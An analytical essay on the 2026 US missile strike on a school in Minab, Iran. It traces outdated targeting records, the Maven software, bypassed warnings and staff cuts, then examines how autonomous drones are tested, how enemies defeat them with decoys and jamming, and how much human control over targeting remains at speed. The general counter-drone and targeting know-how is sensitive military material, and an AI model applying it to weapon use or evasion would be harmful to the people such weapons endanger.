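On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American targeting records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although a wall had separated the school from the neighbouring base for about a decade. People who have looked into the strike mostly agree on this, but they disagree about why nobody noticed that the records were out of date.

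The most detailed account is Bloomberg's investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg spoke to officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and to more than two dozen other people, all of whom asked not to be named.

### A school with a military record

The school stands on land that used to be part of an IRGC naval compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that it is less than 100 yards from the naval installation and cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and reports separate entrances by early 2016. The Post adds that the school might still have been affiliated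 with the IRGC's navy, but an affiliation wouldn't make it a naval base.

A 2018 satellite image of the school shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* mentions that Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings.

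At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. It is unclear whether the note identified the site as a school, which would have made it much harder to overlook. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, while a headline in The Decoder describes a note saying that it was a school.

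The main database kept the old classification. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled the school as a target and passed that label to Central Command, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a later Times report that the planners' satellite pictures were seven years out of date and did not show the school. That is puzzling, because the pictures would then date from early 2019, and the football pitch was already visible in 2018. Perhaps the pictures were older than the Times reported, or perhaps they showed the building but nobody recognised it as a school.

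### From the database to the strike

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and prioritised the IRGC's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had a few days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

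Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among Maven's recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that preparing proposed target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

The people who then reviewed the proposal included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. They reportedly remained highly confident throughout that the site was military.

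CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had warned staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed these warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of them said senior commanders had not wanted to delay the target lists significantly (Consortium News, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026).

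According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, the missiles hit the school at about 11:15 a.m., an hour and a half after the attack on Iran began. It was a Saturday, a normal school day in Iran. Some parents had already gone to fetch their children when the missiles hit.

No autonomous weapon chose the school. Tomahawk missiles fly to targets that people have selected, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the two that hit the school were aimed at something else.

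### How many people died?

According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, listed at least 156 dead: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

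Earlier figures were mostly higher. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 dead; Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, at least 168; and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. A UN letter in July also mentioned 168, as information received, not as a final count. The mission's figure is probably the best available because it is recent and comes from an investigation. The differences don't affect any of the explanations for the strike.

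### The investigations

On 7 March Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts also identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

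Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. Zachary Cohen of CNN reports that within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which also pointed to the United States. For months, military leaders held off on ordering the third stage, a wider review of all the relevant intelligence.

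In March, Admiral Cooper of Central Command ordered a formal inquiry led by a general from outside the chain of command involved in the strike. Lawfare quotes an unnamed official who told NPR that the inquiry would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". By September, according to Bloomberg's sources, the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

The Pentagon has not published the report. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the findings (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not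 been disclosed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Press accounts differ on which war crime the mission meant. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while the Hindustan Times quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks that covers both the Minab strike and one on the town of Lamerd. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

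Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Satellite images show the wall and the playground, and video and fragments point to a Tomahawk. But the account of what happened inside the American military comes almost entirely from unnamed officials, including the details about the 2019 note, Maven's recommendation, the bypassed warnings and the reviewers' confidence. The claim that the record was outdated is the best supported, because officials described it separately to several news organisations and it fits the satellite images. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is weaker, because it comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources. They had seen the evidence, but some of them may have wanted to spread the blame.

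### Old records, Maven, haste or staff cuts?

Outdated data explains how the school became a possible target. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Former officials told Semafor much the same. Semafor also points out that military AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed site that the military had already identified. This is a good reason to doubt that AI mistook the school for a base, since people had already made that mistake years before.

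Officials who blame reliance on Maven told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

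Palantir's reply is convincing about the original error, but it doesn't settle whether Maven made that error harder to notice. An officer who sees a site on a list of recommended targets may reasonably assume that a person or program has checked that it is still military. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The feature could have been useful in February, although that doesn't show Palantir had a duty to provide it then.

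CNN's account complicates the claim that people trusted software too much. The New Arab doesn't name the platform that showed the warnings about old intelligence. If it was Maven, the staff ignored the software when it was right. If it was a separate program, both accounts could be true, because one group might have overridden the warnings and another, working later in Maven, might have seen a target with no sign of a problem.

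NDTV goes beyond this evidence when it writes that overreliance on AI "was behind" the strike. Bloomberg's sources described several failures and did not claim that software had ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he cited no findings from the inquiry.

Haste is also a plausible cause. General Caine described months and years of planning, but the military could have collected possible targets over years and still chosen the final list in days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, contrasted such haste with combat, where an army under attack has no time to plan. She told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing", especially in a war started by choice. Her argument is strong, because the United States could have taken another week to check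 its list.

The fourth explanation is that Hegseth had cut the staff who assess risks to civilians. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Bloomberg's sources said Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90 percent in total, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. The Economist, as relayed by Hvylya, reported a smaller cut at Central Command that left a third of the earlier staff. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Officials said this one did not happen partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of the planning.

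The cuts would have made a full review almost impossible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check one target against a recent satellite image and a public map. A list of 1,000 targets would then take 250 hours. Ten people working 12 hours a day could finish in just over two days, but one person would need about three weeks.

Even so, the larger team never corrected the record. Its job was to assess planned strikes, and someone else was probably responsible for correcting thousands of database entries.

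### Which check would have stopped the strike?

The most useful check would have been to require someone to look at a recent image before approving any target based on old intelligence. The evidence had been visible for about eight years. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon already had a weaker form of this check, but commanders could bypass it when in a hurry.

Adding another approval step would probably have done much less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of four reviewers has a 50 percent chance of catching a wrong label. If they check independently, all four will miss it only about 6 percent of the time:

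0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

But if all four rely on the same database entry, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that all of them make it may be close to 50 percent. A lawyer can judge whether attacking a naval facility is lawful without learning that the facility is now a school.

Connecting the 2019 note to the main database might also have worked, if the note was clear and somebody acted on it. But it would have helped only at sites where an analyst had happened to notice a change. A search of Google Maps might have found the school in minutes, but some other schools and clinics won't be on a public map.

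A civilian-harm review would have had a good chance of finding the school, even if the reviewers had accepted the old label. Reviewers map the civilians around a target, and American forces also attacked the naval base next door, so a search for schools near the base would probably have found one less than 100 yards away. Bloomberg, however, says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site.

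### Would a slower process without AI have caught it?

Haste and AI do not necessarily explain the strike. The wrong label went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry, and people have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had put the wrong building on the target list, and American databases still listed the embassy at its previous address.

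But a slower staff might have been able to investigate more of its doubtful targets. It would also have produced a shorter list, which might not have included the school. A list of 1,000 targets that is 99 percent correct contains ten wrong entries. At the same error rate, a list of only the 100 most important targets would contain one on average, and the staff would have ten times as long to check each target.

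A delay might also have saved lives in Minab, even if no one had noticed that the school was on the target list by mistake. The school was open because its teachers and parents didn't know a war was about to start. By the next morning, few parents would have sent their children to a school beside a naval base.

The staff could also have used the hours that Maven saved to check the targets. Software could do the first check by comparing each target's entry with new images and public maps, as Palantir's new feature may partly do. But if the software flags 300 of 1,000 targets the night before an attack, commanders will still have to decide whether to delay the attack, drop those targets or ignore the warnings.

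## Can such systems be shown to be reliable before a war?

The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab apparently flew where planners had sent them. The planners had good reason to expect this, because the US Navy has fired Tomahawks in wars since 1991. A drone that has sat in storage for two years before its first war has no such record, and neither does the software that will pick its targets, so its owners have to rely on tests.

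A reliable weapon has to work when its crew needs it and attack only what the crew means it to attack. Testers can count failed launches fairly easily, but measuring how often a drone would attack a fishing boat is much harder, because they have to put fishing boats, or good imitations of them, in front of it.

### From the workshop to the war

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification. They control the conditions so that they can tell what caused a failure. For a drone meant to attack landing ships, they might run the recognition software on new pictures, put the electronics in a cold chamber, feed false satellite signals into the receiver, and then fly the drone at a barge. They can also simulate thousands of attacks overnight. But a simulation includes only the waves, jammers and decoys that somebody programmed into it, so running more simulations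 won't reveal a weakness to a kind of jamming that nobody anticipated.

In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange, often against other troops who play the enemy. Testers may discover that a tired crew loads the wrong map, or that salt air corrodes the launcher. Militaries can learn some of the same lessons from exercises. In 2026 a US Navy drone-boat unit went to Poland to play the attacker in BALTOPS, a Baltic naval exercise, so that allied navies could practise defending themselves (*U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Because the attack was simulated, the exercise couldn't show how many boats would survive real gunfire.

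Monitoring after fielding means recording how a weapon behaves in service and reporting faults to its developers. It can cover real combat, and it can catch rare faults because troops use a weapon far more often than testers do, but a fault may already have killed someone by the time it is found. Monitoring also works badly for one-way drones, because the recordings are destroyed when the drone explodes. If the drone has no radio link, its crew may never learn whether it hit a rocket launcher or a tractor. Drones in storage provide even less information. Inspectors can find flat batteries and cracked seals, but they can't observe how a drone chooses targets until it flies.

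### What do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose a drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, each trial has a 99 percent chance of success, and the chance of 300 successes in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is about 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make the clean run even less likely, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. If a force then launches 2,000 of these drones, a 1 percent rate means about 20 failures:

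2,000 × 0.01 = 20

Twenty failures is roughly the upper limit at this level of confidence, and the real rate may be far lower. (When no trial fails, the limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.) A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, or just over 30 failures in 2,000 launches.

Some failures matter much more than others. If a commander expects to lose 70 percent of her drones to enemy fire, she will hardly notice 20 that fall into the sea, but 20 that hit passenger ferries could kill hundreds of people. To show that a drone attacks the wrong ship in fewer than one launch in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 trials without such an error. At the LUCAS price of $35,000 each, the drones alone would cost $2.1 billion.

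But 300 trials with LUCAS drones would cost $10.5 million, while 300 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles would cost $900 million. Cheap drones are therefore much easier to test properly than expensive missiles, an advantage their supporters could emphasize more.

A trial also has to create conditions in which the failure being tested for could happen. Flying 300 drones at a barge on an empty range tests the engine and guidance 300 times, but doesn't test whether a drone would avoid attacking a ferry. Testers could anchor old trawlers near the barge so that the drones could pick a wrong target, though an anchored trawler is easier to distinguish from a landing ship than a moving ferry full of cars is.

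### When every drone has the same fault

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so that one drone's failure doesn't make the next drone's more likely. This is roughly true of cracked propellers but not of software errors, because 2,000 drones running the same program all have the same errors.

Suppose 2,000 drones run the same program, which fails whenever it meets a certain type of radar interference, and there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy uses this interference on the first day. With these invented numbers, the average over many wars would be 20 failures per war, but in 99 wars out of 100 no drones would fail, and in the remaining war all 2,000 would. If each drone instead had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, nearly every war would have between about 11 and 29 failures. Planners can make up for 20 independent failures by launching about 20 more drones,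 but if the interference disables the program, extra drones running it would fail too.

Correlation also makes the trials less informative. If testers fly 30 drones a day for ten days, and success depends mostly on each day's weather, light and jamming, the 300 flights are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The testers would learn more from 100 flights spread over four seasons and several coasts than from another 300 in the same two weeks.

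The US Navy had something like a shared failure in May 2025, while trying to launch 30 drone boats. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American weapons company Anduril. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in its own follow-up report it complained that company representatives had misguided the military.

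In peacetime, idling is a sensible response when a boat's software cannot determine what to do, although the boats that idled in the exercise became a hazard to other vessels. In a war in the Taiwan Strait, a group of boats that stopped together would be easy to sink.

A force can reduce this risk by buying drones with different software from different suppliers. It then has to train crews on several systems and test each program separately, which takes money and time. The programs may still share some mistakes if their engineers trained them on the same public image datasets.

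### How does an enemy make tests out of date?

Distribution shift, the gap between test conditions and real ones, is often accidental. In 2025 an Army officer said that Anduril's Ghost X, a small surveillance drone, still needed improvements in "power management in extreme cold" (DroneXL, 2025). An army can prepare for cold by testing in Alaska because the weather doesn't adapt to the tests, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the drone fails and then create them.

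Suppose testers try a drone against ten combinations of decoys and jamming, and it works against nine. If the enemy chose among the ten at random, the drone would succeed 90 percent of the time. But an enemy who has found the combination that defeats the drone will use it every time, and the success rate will fall to zero. The average result is therefore a poor guide to a war. Commanders need to know the worst result and how hard it would be for the enemy to find the combination that causes it.

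An enemy can learn what a drone is programmed to attack by examining a captured one, as Ukrainian investigators did when they read the target list on the unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike. The enemy can then build decoys that resemble those targets, or jam the frequencies the drone uses. Some countermeasures need no new equipment. A landing ship's crew could stack containers on deck to change the ship's outline, or sail close beside a merchant ship.

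On the first day of a war, though, the enemy has had the least time to study the weapon. A new drone may do better in its first raid than in its tenth, which is a good reason to keep its design secret. But secrecy makes testing harder, because foreign ships and satellites can watch trials at sea. Secrecy is also not always possible. LUCAS is a copy of an Iranian drone, so Iran already knew a lot about how such an airframe flies.

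Testers can ask a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to find ways to defeat the drone. A good red team will find many weaknesses that the designers missed. But it has to guess which jammers and tactics China or Russia is holding back, and it can't jam satellite navigation freely in peacetime because airliners use the same signals.

### Updates, and weapons that keep learning

After engineers fix a fault, some earlier tests may no longer apply to the weapon. If they change only the terrain photographs, the earlier tests of the engine and warhead are still good evidence. If they retrain the recognition software, they can't assume that the 300 clean trials apply to the new version, because retraining can introduce errors in cases the old version got right. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy therefore requires engineers to retest a changed system and check that the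 changes haven't degraded its critical safety features. Computers can run old recordings through the new software in a few hours, but repeating 300 live launches for each monthly update would take 3,600 drones a year, which would cost $126 million at the LUCAS price.

Leaving the software alone is also risky. If the enemy has started using a decoy that fools the old version, the army has to choose between a well-tested program it knows will fail and a new one it has barely tested. Most armies at war would choose the new program, and they would usually be right.

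Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to certify. Homeland Security Newswire points out that certification covers specified conditions at one point in time, so approval means less as the system changes. Ten drones learning in ten different places could become ten slightly different weapons, and testing one would reveal less about the other nine. Engineers retrain most of today's systems between missions instead, so continual learning is mainly a reason for caution about future designs.

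### Ten projects under review

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how the Pentagon develops its AI. Ten parts of the department each answered questions about one project, and some of these projects involve automatic target recognition. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty summarises several of the ten, including sensors that would spot enemy drones for a future infantry fighting vehicle, target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and a system that would let drones from different manufacturers operate together.

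Officials for six projects said they had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report from KJZZ. Four said their requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 Pentagon memo that calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

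The six identified risks are probably the least worrying of these results. A team that examines a new weapon carefully ought to find some, and the four teams that reported none may have looked less hard. The answers about requirements are more serious, because testers normally test a weapon against its requirements. If nobody has written down that target-recognition software must cope with decoys, the software could pass every required test without facing a decoy. But the tenets are broad, and a project's written requirements could neglect them even if its engineers test it well. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the document was "a memo" and not a department instruction.

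She also said some of the projects were at an early stage. A team still building a prototype may reasonably not know who will monitor the weapon in five years. Even so, monitoring is easier to arrange if engineers plan for it early, since the weapon may need a recorder or a way to transmit data.

The GAO review is good evidence that these gaps exist in some Pentagon AI projects, but it is a weak basis for judging the department as a whole. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes the auditors' warning that ten cases can't show how common the problems are. Officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GAO didn't pick its ten at random, and even if it had, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before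 a January 2026 strategy required the department to adopt AI faster.

Two of the written answers point to practical obstacles for testers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and the Marine Corps said it couldn't get the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems. If a supplier won't disclose its training pictures, testers can't be sure that the test pictures weren't among them, and a score of 95 percent might be partly due to that overlap.

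### Who does the testing?

The Pentagon has also cut some of the staff who would check such scores. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in the 1980s after complaints that the Pentagon was fielding weapons that didn't work as advertised. MIT Technology Review reported that the office's staff would fall from 94 to about 45. Hegseth's order described the functions he was removing as redundant or not required by law.

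The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the trials can continue. The office reviews test plans for major programmes and reports independently on the results. With half the staff, it will probably have less time to spot flaws such as a new drone being tested only in good weather, or against a jammer the manufacturer helped choose.

The Pentagon asked its Responsible AI Division to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. Officials told auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, although the department has agreed to address its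 staffing needs. At least one of the ten posts, for an ethicist, is not a testing job.

Jane Pinelis, who once led AI assurance at the Pentagon, said in late 2023 that it struggled to recruit and keep people who could test AI because private companies paid far more, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A National Academies report on Air Force AI had recently called the standards for testing AI immature. AI has improved a lot since then, so a shortage of people who can test it is now a bigger problem.

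### Drone boats in trials and in service

In July 2025, two months after the boats running Lattice idled, the Navy held another test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes another accident a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing a drone boat made by the American company BlackSea when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical help.

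A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Such faults are common in systems with several suppliers. The boat and the autonomy software can each pass their own tests but still fail to exchange messages correctly, and only a test of the complete system is likely to expose this. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software.

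Aircraft failed too. DroneXL reports crashes of Anduril's Altius, one of the drones the Pentagon bought through Replicator, and a rotor malfunction in a Ghost X, which the company said it had fixed. In a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, an Anduril spokesperson called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Five failures in 500 tests would be respectable for a new drone, while 50 would be alarming. The spokesperson's description may be fair, but outsiders can't calculate the failure rate without the full count of tests and failures.

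The public record for 2026 looks better. On 17 July, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, the Navy drove an armed drone boat into the side of the USS Peleliu, a decommissioned assault ship, and blew a large hole at the waterline. The Maritime Executive reports that a larger boat made by Saronic had carried out the first American one-way boat attack in combat several days earlier, at Bandar Abbas in Iran. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) describes another Saronic boat in service.

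These successes are real, but one hit in one attempt is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The Peleliu also had no crew to steer away or shoot back. Public accounts of successes and failures aren't a fair sample either, because journalists tend to hear about the crashes and navies tend to publish videos of the hits.

### Does early fielding find what ranges miss?

Many officials and companies think the answer to these problems is to give weapons to troops sooner. A Pentagon spokesperson defended the drone-boat tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and Anduril's spokesperson said the company pushed its systems to their limits to learn. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He is right that delay is risky, since drones still in testing when an invasion fleet sails would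 be practically useless to Taiwan.

Ukraine is the best evidence for fielding early. Ukrainian companies made 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024, by Fedorov's count, while Western drones had limited impact. Anduril, for example, had sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. When a crew reports a new jammer, Ukrainian manufacturers can start working on a fix the same week. But their drones are also cheaper and easier to get, so faster learning explains only part of the difference.

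Early fielding works when crews can report what went wrong, engineers can fix it before the next important use, and the failures do little damage. An unarmed drone boat on patrol meets these conditions fairly well. If it loses its way, a ship can usually collect it and its recordings. For reconnaissance, the Navy already widely uses the type of boat that hit the Peleliu. Those hours at sea are useful evidence of how well the boat's engine and navigation work, but not of how well it chooses targets.

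The argument for early fielding is much weaker for armed drones that an army keeps in storage for the first day of a war. Giving them to a unit that never flies them reveals nothing about their software. If all of them share a fault, the army may discover it only when it launches them all at once, and the defenders may not get a second chance. Early fielding is also a bad way to find errors that kill civilians, because the army discovers each one only after people have died.

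People do not always fix the faults they find. Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews had seen identification equipment fail in the same way in many exercises.

Troops can run a cheaper but more limited test by flying drones in peacetime with the warheads removed and a person in control, while the recognition software runs in the background and records what it would have attacked. Carmakers use a similar method, called shadow mode, for driver-assistance software. A coastal patrol could collect thousands of the software's decisions about real ferries and trawlers. The software would not encounter Chinese decoys or jamming, so this method is better for finding cases where it would attack civilian ships than for predicting how many landing ships the drones would hit.

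A war may also begin before anyone has finished testing the weapons. Pinelis said that if they were less than ready by then, "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision". That person needs to know which parts of the weapon have failed and under what conditions. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but not its lane-keeping feature. Similarly, if a drone often confuses ferries with landing ships, a commander might use it only in areas that ferries have left.

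## Can people keep control at this speed?

A commander who knows that a drone confuses ferries with landing ships can act on that knowledge only if she can still decide where the drone goes or call it back. Diplomats, officers and campaigners mostly agree that people should keep control of weapons, but they disagree about how much a person has to do and when.

### Two phrases for human control

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Roff and Moyes start from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN delegates. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control. By that standard,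 a weapon can have a human in the loop and still not be under meaningful human control.

*Beyond Killer Robots*, a public-opinion survey by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), describes human control as requiring a person to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. An operator would need to see why the software identified a ship as a landing ship, and have time to disagree. A commander would need to know enough about the weapon and the area to take responsibility for what happens there.

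The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is a weaker requirement. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that also defines an autonomous weapon. Designers have to give operators controls they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders have to use the weapon with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war and their rules of engagement, but they don't have to look at every target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of human judgment that fits every case.

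Some flexibility is sensible, because an officer has time to review a strike planned for months but not to approve fire from a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile. But that flexibility also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. A commander who approves 500 targets in an hour could call her judgment appropriate without violating any specific sentence in it.

The two phrases are closer in practice than the argument over them suggests. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) found many parallels between them once people spelled out what they meant. The UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which borrows from both. But 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, so the wording evidently matters to them.

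American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. In the guidance, the Pentagon foresees a change from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but warns against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June the White House also ordered a quick update of the autonomy directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the risks and asked what would protect people if the revision limited commanders' and operators' judgment.

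Under either phrase, a person needs information, time, authority and a working way to stop the weapon in order to control an attack. Three of these may not be enough. In the Gettysburg accident, the officer with the authority to order a ceasefire took almost five minutes to do so.

A Senate committee tried to define the American phrase more exactly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's list includes supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fallback, enough monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. The list doesn't include enough time to intervene, although an operator with two seconds to use a stop button has very little control.

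### How long is there to check a target?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If one officer had reviewed 1,000 targets during that day, without sleeping, she would have had about 86 seconds for each:

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

But a large headquarters can review many targets at once. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 50 times as long:

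86.4 seconds × 50 = 4,320 seconds = 72 minutes

In 72 minutes, a team could compare a building's record with recent pictures, search public maps and call someone who knows the area. Teams have that long only if all 50 work around the clock. If each works a single 12-hour shift with no replacement, the time falls to 36 minutes.

Extra teams don't give the general who approves the attacks any more time. If he has to approve all 1,000 targets in a day, he still has 86 seconds for each, however well his teams have prepared them. He can delegate some approvals, or he can trust the teams and read only the difficult cases. Most generals would probably do both, which would give much of the real control to whoever decides which cases are difficult.

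Approving targets before the war leaves more time for each of the rest. If a staff had already approved 900 of the 1,000, as in the earlier invented example, fifty teams would have only two new targets each, or 12 hours per target. That average is also misleading, because a staff can have plenty of time for most targets and almost none for the few that move. A missile launcher, for example, may drive back into its tunnel in ten minutes.

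Approvals for the 900 older targets can go out of date before the attack, as the record of the school in Minab did, but the staff could check those targets again. At the earlier rate of 15 minutes each, 50 people could recheck all 1,000 targets in five hours. So for a planned attack, the main shortage is of people assigned to check targets, or of willingness to wait for them. But no number of extra staff will help an air-defence crew that has 93 seconds before a missile arrives.

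Faster software increases the pressure to shorten human review. Admiral Cooper said, in a statement quoted by CSET, that AI can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. Suppose a target used to take six hours from detection to attack, including 20 minutes of human review. Cutting the review would have saved little time. If software reduces everything else to one minute, the review takes up about 95 percent of the total, and a commander who wants to go faster has almost nothing else to cut.

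### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A reviewer with 72 minutes may still show automation bias and accept whatever the software proposes. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

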